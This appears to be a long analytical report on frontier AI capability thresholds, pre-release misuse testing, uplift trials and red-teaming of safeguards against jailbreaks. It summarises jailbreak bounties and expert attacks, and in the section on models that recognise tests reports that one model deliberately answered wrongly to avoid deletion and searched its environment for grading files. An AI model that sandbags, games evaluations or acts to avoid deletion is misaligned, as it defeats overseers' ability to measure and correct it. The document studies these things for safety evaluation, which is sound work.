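Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biology threshold but not the higher one. It explained that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept that model below the higher threshold. In November the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which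 ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The time saved suggests that the model is a powerful assistant, but the feasibility scores suggest that it cannot yet replace a leading specialist, which is what Anthropic's higher threshold is about.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major model releases, agrees with the classification but asks what number would have changed it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." This is a serious problem for any threshold that a model misses because of a few specific weaknesses. If the main weakness is poor judgement, a new training method or a better way to combine the model with other tools could suddenly overcome it, even if earlier tests showed only gradual progress.

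The tests are also hard to repeat often. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of Anthropic's case for that model depended on the model's failures in exercises run with people. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, describes the earlier wording as focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the May 2026 version, the test was whether a model could functionally substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this change a clarification. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models. It also judged that, without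 safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the earlier wording, this second finding might have been enough to cross the threshold.

Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance exactly which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. This argument has some merit, because a fixed score on a fixed test can quickly become a poor measure of capability. But a developer that decides what counts only after seeing the results can always find a reason to proceed. Europe's code takes a middle course by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, and to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. They must also run lighter tests at set points during development, and their safety margins must allow for tests that fail to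 bring out a model's full capabilities and for improvements after the assessment. These requirements don't guarantee warning of a sudden jump in capabilities, but they make the developer describe the next dangerous level before a model reaches it.

### Marginal risk and public information

Every threshold that measures uplift needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares its model with the tools of 2021. With a fixed baseline like this, measured uplift grows as models improve. Marginal risk is measured against a moving baseline of whatever is available on the day of release, including other AI models. The state laws' exclusion falls between the two, because its baseline includes public information but not other AI models.

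There is a good case for both the marginal approach and the exclusion. Refusing to repeat what is in a standard textbook inconveniences students and barely slows an attacker. Withholding a model that merely matches one already free to download sacrifices its benefits for little gain in safety. Comparing models with the alternatives also reserves the most expensive testing for releases that could change what attackers can do. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for those well below them. They also note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, so a developer's claim of low marginal risk often has little evidence to support it.

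The statutory exclusion covers only information, but much of a model's value to an attacker may lie in finding the relevant parts, adapting them to the attacker's situation and correcting mistakes. Even if a developer shows that all its model's answers appear in published papers, a beginner may have been unable to use those papers without the model.

The main objection to using marginal risk is that small increases compound, as Bengio and colleagues warned. If ten successive releases each make a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than the one before, the total increase is about 160%, even though every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Europe's code has a version of this problem. It exempts signatories from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public, so one developer's release can relax the security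 expected of many others.

A fixed baseline catches the accumulation, but it doesn't show whether withholding a particular model would help. If the ninth model is already on thousands of computers, withholding an almost identical tenth will not bring the risk back down. A developer should therefore report results against both the moving baseline, which shows what this release would change, and the fixed one, which shows how much danger has built up. Regulators need the fixed-baseline result most, because no single developer is responsible for the total. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend periodic reviews of whether cumulative progress has shifted the right threshold for release.

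### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues' argument that open-weight models should meet a lower threshold, introduced earlier, depends on four dimensions.

**Deployment environment** is where and under what controls people use the model. Published weights can end up anywhere, including in places with no oversight.

The **threat source** is who or what might cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Publishing a model's weights exposes it to all of them.

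**Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible, which for open weights includes whatever fine-tuning could bring out.

**Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand the harm and recover. Better network defences and checks by companies that make DNA to order increase it. Open weights can also help, since defenders can run and adapt the model themselves.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. This requires an overall judgement, which is flexible but hard for a regulator to check. There is also a danger of counting the loss of safeguards twice. If a developer has already tested a fine-tuned copy with its refusals removed, the result includes that loss. Any further reduction in the threshold has to be justified by the remaining differences, mainly that more people can use the model and that nobody can monitor or withdraw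 it.

Resilience is also hard to account for because it varies between countries and over time, while model weights spread everywhere and remain available. A developer that judges resilience by the best-defended country will underestimate the risk to other countries.

### One test result and two decisions

Suppose a developer runs the electricity test on a new model, with the threshold set at 10%. Without safeguards, the model reaches the control systems in 40 of 200 attempts, or 20%. At that rate, the model would raise the criminal group's overall chance of success from 0.2% to 2%.

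The developer then tests the hosted version, with refusals, filters and account monitoring in place, and skilled red-teamers succeed in one attempt out of 200. That 0.5% success rate is lower than what the criminals achieve at this step on their own. The developer can also close suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if someone finds a reliable way past the filters. It can therefore reasonably offer this version to the public.

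If the developer publishes the weights, the relevant figure is at least 20%, and fine-tuning for cyberattacks might raise it. That puts the model well over the threshold, so the developer should not publish the weights, even though the model and the original test are the same.

Two developments could change that decision. If electricity companies improved their monitoring, repeating the test against the new defences might produce six successes in 200, or 3%. Publication would then be easier to justify, provided companies elsewhere had improved too. Alternatively, another developer might publish a model that succeeds 38 times in 200. The marginal risk of the second release would then be small, but the group's chance of success would still be about ten times what it was before either model existed.

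## Testing a model for misuse capabilities before release

A capability threshold is useful only if a good test can show whether a model has reached it. Developers first have to decide exactly what they are testing. They usually start with inexpensive question sets, then move to realistic tasks that the model carries out with tools, and reserve trials with human participants for the models that worry them most.

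### Preparing the model

A model's weights change until training ends, so a test result applies only to the saved copy that was tested, with the settings and instructions used. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a near-final copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and cautioned that their figures are not exactly comparable with those for the released version. A few days of extra training may not matter much, but a developer that continues training for weeks, or adds a skill such as operating a computer, should at least repeat the quick tests. The team behind Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, tests every release candidate by hand, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

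Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse. For example, the released gpt-oss model scored about zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it declined to answer them. A version that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do well in biology scored above the human experts' score of about 20%.

Some developers leave refusals in place during testing and correct the score for them afterwards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the US company's first open-weight model, scored 37.9% on a set of advanced biology questions, or 39.8% after leaving out the questions it refused. This method is weaker because the refused questions may be the ones most relevant to misuse, and leaving them out does not show how well the model would have answered them.

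As the last step in preparing the test, testers give the model tools and enough computing time. They run it inside a harness, software that lets it search the web, execute code, keep notes and try again after a mistake. They also decide how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. In a Reflection AI test of whether a model could get DNA orders past safety screening, Beam averaged 27.9%, but reached 51.6% when testers counted only the best of three attempts at each task.

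The relevant figure depends on whether the attacker can check each answer before acting on it. An attacker who can do so gets the benefit of the best attempt, while one who cannot gets something closer to the average. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded team searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

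### The European rules on elicitation

Under Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to testing models with state-of-the-art elicitation. This must guard against testers failing to bring out the model's abilities and against the model deceiving them, for instance by deliberately performing badly, which testers call sandbagging. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation that attackers in the relevant scenario could manage, and must give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in normal use.

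The appendix lists fine-tuning only as one example of a technique, but when a model's weights are published, a developer probably cannot match a capable attacker without it.

Under Appendix 3, testing teams also need expertise in both AI evaluation and the relevant hazard. They must have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the scores. They also need enough time. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum.

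Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the signatory searched early but found no qualified evaluators. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The signatory must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. This exception depends on how well the benchmarks distinguish between models. If both models score near the top of the scale, equal scores do not show that they are equally safe.

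The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation by late 2025. Anthropic reported using tools, extra computing time, repeated rounds of prompt improvement and model versions that do not refuse requests. OpenAI reported similar methods without specifying which tests used which methods. Google DeepMind described tools, prompting and up to 50 attempts per task, but the comparison lists no model version without refusals. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

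The comparison covers only what companies published, so a blank entry may reflect secrecy or weak testing. Not all eight companies had signed the code. Meta, which declined to sign, has since begun to publish more. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch that model, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers tests for chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

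### Question sets and realistic tasks

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run because a developer can automate hundreds of questions, repeat them for every new version and compare many models. They are mainly useful for ruling out danger, since a model that cannot answer basic questions about handling viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. A high score is less conclusive, because answering a well-posed question is much easier than working out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing.

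Frontier models now score too high for question sets to be of much use in ruling out danger. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Every model beat the median expert, which takes a score of 31%. Scores ranged from 48.3% to 61%, with Beam the highest. Although no model came close to 100%, the question set was saturated for this purpose, meaning that the models did too well for it to separate the safe from the dangerous or to rule out danger from any of the 13.

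If test questions leak, a model may have seen the answers in training. To avoid this, OpenAI asked specialists with doctorates to write up laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. It then tested whether models could identify what had gone wrong in them. Such test sets take far more expert time to produce, and they become less useful once they leak or models improve.

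Realistic tasks come closer to what an attacker would need. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave models software tools and three biology tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders. Every model did better than the median human expert on all three. The researchers also checked some of the work in a real laboratory, where a robot running a model's instructions assembled DNA.

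These tasks still cover only parts of a longer process. Reflection AI used ten DNA sequences for each of the two tasks it borrowed from this benchmark. It cautioned that passing the automated checks does not show that a supplier would accept the order or that the DNA would assemble correctly. With so few sequences, two or three unusual ones could also change a model's ranking.

To test for cyberattack capabilities, testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Success is easy to verify, but most exercises are isolated puzzles with no defenders watching. A more demanding test requires the model to work its way through a simulated network. In OpenAI's 2025 study, no model completed any of five such tests without hints.

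A zero like this is good evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard enough, and it also matters why the model failed. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because of poor general habits, such as managing its time badly, using its tools badly and giving up on promising approaches too early. Better training or a better harness could fix those habits without teaching the model anything new about hacking.

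Weak elicitation can also show in the results. Reflection AI ran Beam on 50 capture-the-flag exercises with a harness it had not tuned for cybersecurity. Most of the models it compared with Beam solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy exercises. Beam solved only nine of them, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A model that can do the hard exercises should usually manage the easy ones, so the harness, or refusals, may have held it back. Reflection AI acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the score materially but argues that the gap between Beam and a fully autonomous attacker is too wide for this to matter. The company may be right, but also reporting results with a tuned harness would have given outsiders more reason to believe it.

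### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Only trials with people measure uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative public trial for biology. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

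Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which supplies to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

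The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it.

Other measures were more favourable to the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was larger and significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62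 times.

Several findings may explain why the benefit was modest. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for the DNA assembly task, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

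Results on computer-based work look very different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this trial with another 2026 study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because models may be much better at helping beginners with analysis than with physical work. A developer that tests only on a computer may therefore overestimate the danger somewhat, but it would be unwise to assume that physical work will remain a barrier.

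Trials like this take too much time for any developer to run one for every model. Participants in this one attended an average of 37 sessions and together spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

### How many people a trial needs

It is tempting to read "no significant difference" as "no uplift". Whether that is justified depends mainly on the size of the trial.

Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a task using the internet alone, and that a model doubles this to 10%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

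n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

Here 0.075 is the average of the two success rates and 0.925 is the corresponding failure rate. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The trial would need about 870 people in total, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. By the same method, a trial with 75 people in each group would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the doubling.

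Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. Success rates were much lower than expected, and at those rates they calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This is higher than one in five partly because they tested only for an improvement. Their main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

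Testers can learn more from the same number of people by counting intermediate steps, because far more participants reach the early steps than the last one. But early progress may not lead to success, so a model that gets twice as many beginners halfway through a process that almost nobody finishes has not necessarily made an attack more likely.

Researchers can also have participants write plans instead of doing the work, which is much cheaper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In the study, 527 people with limited scientific training planned hypothetical attacks with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Some first planned without the model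 and then revised their plans with it, so the researchers could measure how much it helped people both create plans and improve them.

Even this approach takes a lot of expert time. Amazon's study produced roughly 700 plans, and at least four specialists graded each one without knowing whether the planner had used the model. The grades are also informed guesses, since nobody can ethically carry out the plans to see whether they work.

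### Comparing the result with the threshold

Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before seeing the results, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measurement scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded these limits.

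The strictness of these criteria favours the developer. With dozens of measures, some would appear significant by luck, so the researchers demanded stronger evidence for each. They also required an improvement in both kinds of plan. Both choices reduce false alarms but make the study more likely to miss a real effect, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test. A developer using this method should also report effects that narrowly missed the criteria, as Amazon did for chemical weapons.

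Reflection AI drew a strong conclusion from a weakly designed trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, both open-weight models. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices.

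The trial cannot support that conclusion. It had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. It was also far too small. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a group of ten would still contain no successes 35% of the time. The person who scored 56 might have been unusually able, or might be an example of the uplift the trial was meant to detect. Reflection AI states that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, and it treats the trial as only one piece of evidence, so its firm conclusion about both models is odd.

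Automated tests allow much larger samples, but their results are uncertain too. If the electricity test has a threshold of 10% and a model reaches the control systems in 18 of 200 attempts, its measured success rate is 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%. The developer therefore cannot be confident that the true rate is below 10%. If the measured rate stayed at 9%, the developer would need more than 3,000 attempts to bring the top of the interval under the threshold.

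A cautious developer would compare the top of the interval, rather than the measured rate, with the threshold. It would also record that the interval covers only chance variation across repeated attempts at the same test, and does not allow for a better harness, a different network or a more skilled attacker. The final report should state the version tested, the tools and time allowed, the number of attempts, the interval, and any planned test that the developer did not complete.

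### OpenAI's worst-case study and later open-weight releases

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. It assumed the attacker would have technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, OpenAI's researchers used the company's best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release the resulting versions.

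Wallace and colleagues compared those versions with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. On outside tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two performed about equally. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning improved the model little, and it still performed worse than o3.

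OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level even after fine-tuning. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

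This is the right kind of test for open weights, and OpenAI made generous assumptions about what an attacker could do. Because it did not fine-tune the rival models, it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a later attacker could do better. The comparison with o3 also does not show how far gpt-oss was below the threshold for "High" capability in biology. gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, but OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" the month before, so the threshold lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

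Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. In July 2026, the US company Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its Inkling model. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, along with tests by four outside organisations. The company also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, which test scores alone would not show. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

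The Apertus team tests versions with their refusals removed, and gives early access to a private security company and two Swiss government laboratories. Testing without refusals shows what the model already knows, but not what an attacker could add with further training. Reflection AI based its rating of Beam's biological risk on knowledge tests, tool-using tasks, refusal tests, the trial with 20 people and outside evaluation. It does not list any tests of a fine-tuned version, although anyone can now fine-tune the model.

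Expectations for testing may be rising. The late-2025 comparison found nothing from five developers, including Z.AI. Z.AI has since written a framework with Concordia AI that treats worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release (Tse and colleagues). If other developers accept this, a company that skips the step will find it harder to call its testing state of the art.

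### Models that recognise tests, short deadlines and new tools

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Reflection AI looked for remarks in Beam's reasoning that showed it recognised a test. These remarks were about as common in its safety tests as with ordinary users' requests, except in tests of attempts to get past its refusals. During the biology tasks, Beam also searched its working environment for files that might contain grading criteria or expected answers, but found nothing useful.

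In another experiment, Reflection AI told Beam that showing advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion. Beam sometimes answered questions wrongly to hide what it knew. A second model detected this with high accuracy by reading Beam's output, but the experiment shows that a current open-weight model can sandbag when it has a reason to. Reflection AI notes that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. One warning sign of sandbagging is a much lower score on dangerous questions than on harmless ones of similar difficulty, even after testers have removed the model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also help testers, because it may bring out abilities that the model had been holding back.

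Lack of time is easier to detect. The signs include small samples, unfinished tests, untuned tools and outside evaluators who received the model only days before launch. Some of the best tests cannot fit into a normal release schedule. The laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took 39 working days, not counting recruitment and analysis, which is about twice the 20 days suggested in Appendix 3. A developer that wants evidence from such a trial has to run it on an earlier model, then use quicker tests to judge how much the new one differs.

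Even a careful trial's results go out of date. Two of the companies in that trial released stronger models while it was running, and participants began using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case, since newer biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial is still the best public evidence on how much mid-2025 models helped beginners in a laboratory, but it provides little information about the models of late 2026.

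New tools can make an old model more dangerous without any change to its weights. Because nobody can recall published weights, tests before an open release need a wider safety margin to allow for tools that do not exist yet.

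## Testing the safeguards of a model that the developer hosts

Testers remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do, but red-teamers leave every protection in place when they test its safeguards. They measure how much skill, time and money it takes to get harmful help from the product as sold. The result can change suddenly when someone discovers a new attack or the developer retrains a filter.

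### The claim and the attackers

Testing safeguards starts with a claim that the results could prove wrong. "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague. Anthropic's claims at the launch of Fable 5 concerned universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field, rather than narrow ones, which unlock a particular behaviour. It wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale.

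For the electricity example, a developer might claim that four competent programmers with a month and $20,000 can get the hosted model to reach the control systems in at most 2% of attempts, and that the developer will find and block any working method within two days. The figures are invented, but a red team could test both parts of such a claim. The claim also needs a limit on how many harmless requests the safeguards block, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any red-team test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) covers this step in detail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

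The testers' skills and budget should match those of the attackers the claim covers. Many developers pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws. Bounties attract a wide range of people, but the best attackers may not take part. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a test in which bounty participants found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a developer that relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the system's protection.

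Bounties can also make attacks look easier than they are if participants can keep trying after hundreds of flagged requests, because a criminal would face account closures. To test the two-day detection claim, some red-teamers should use ordinary accounts that the monitoring staff do not know about.

### Testing the layers, then the whole product

Testing each layer separately shows where the protection comes from, but not how well the layers work together. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 95%. If they fail independently, only 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter, and in the worst case 5% get past both.

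Layers that work differently are less likely to fail together. Anthropic's researchers compared ordinary filters with a probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. The results from a probe and a filter overlapped less than the results from two filters, and combining a probe with a filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters.

Two of Anthropic's outside partners tested the Fable 5 safeguards around an older model, Opus 4.8. This approach lets testing start before the new model is finished, but the developer still has to test the safeguards and the new model together, because a more capable model may decode a disguised request that a weaker filter misses.

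Testers also need to define what counts as a successful attack. Getting the model to answer should not count if the answer is useless to the attacker. Disguising a request often makes the answer worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The variation between attacks matters more than the average drop, since attackers will look for methods that do less damage to the answers.

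After fixing a flaw, the developer should repeat the old attacks and commission new ones. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring provide further protection against the other 8.5%. However, a fixed set of tests provides little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

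New versions can also be easier to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The most effective type of attack worked on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.8% to its successor, Fable 5.1. The requests covered ten categories of harm, so the result is not specific to biology or cybersecurity. It is still a good reason to test each new version instead of relying on results from the previous one.

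### Effort, false refusals and running cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has unusually complete figures for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers called an attack a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They tested four designs:

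| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Running cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

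The clearest result is that filters now need less computing. Anthropic's original filters, published in early 2025, added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The last design in the table checks all traffic with a probe that needs almost no extra computing, and sends only about 5.5% of it to a filter that needs more. The expense of running filters is therefore a much weaker excuse for leaving them out than it was in early 2025.

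The evidence that the last design is also the hardest to break is weaker. It is encouraging, but not enough to rank the designs. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last design and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. But if it had been exactly as easy to break as the first design, and the attempts were independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty payments between tests.

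### The UK AI Security Institute's tests and Fable 5

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests many companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the effort required had risen sharply in some cases. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The attack on the earlier model used a publicly known weakness, while the attack on the later one required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

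This progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences. A developer therefore needs a separate result for each kind of misuse it claims to prevent, and cannot expect a more capable model to be safer by default.

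More recent tests have had similar results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks with several steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) says it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same round of testing. In February, the institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation could greatly reduce the human effort an attack takes, so developers should recognize that estimates in hours of expert work can quickly go out of date.

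Anthropic published results from several groups of testers when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the cybersecurity tests:

- A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks.
- An automated attacker, allowed 400 exchanges and able to go back when blocked, succeeded on 5.4% of mostly simple tasks, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8.
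- One company, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed.
- Another, Trajectory Labs, managed to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days, against an earlier version of the safeguards.
- The UK institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two days it had extended the method to tasks in which the model used tools over several steps, but it did not complete a long attack.

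The institute's result is the most informative, because its testers attacked the final version and were still making progress when they ran out of time. The institute warned against comparing its results across tests, since it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. The testers' few hours, compared with seven in the earlier biology test, therefore do not establish that Fable's safeguards were weaker. The result does show that 1,000 hours of bounty work without a universal jailbreak is not strong evidence that experts would also fail.

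### What 300 failed attempts can show

Suppose red-teamers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest success rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

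If no attempt succeeds, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures. Even a 1% success rate is high if attackers can keep trying, since someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation works well for a narrow question, such as how often a filter misses a known attack. If a developer's new filter blocks all of 300 varied examples of a particular bypass, the developer could use that result to support a claim that the filter blocks the bypass at least 99% of the time.

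An average success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the risk from people who learn from failure. An attacker who has failed 50 times knows more than one who is just starting, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. In Anthropic's test of the probe and filter, if every participant had stopped after 20 hours, the researchers would have found no high-risk flaws. The one they did find amounts to a success rate of about 0.0005% per attempt, but whoever finds such a method can reuse it and share it with others, and their next attempts may nearly all succeed.

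The attempts also tend to come from a small number of people. If ten testers make 30 attempts each, and the main uncertainty is whether a given person will find a working method, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300. If none of the ten testers succeeds, the result is still compatible, by the same formula, with up to 26% of similar people succeeding.

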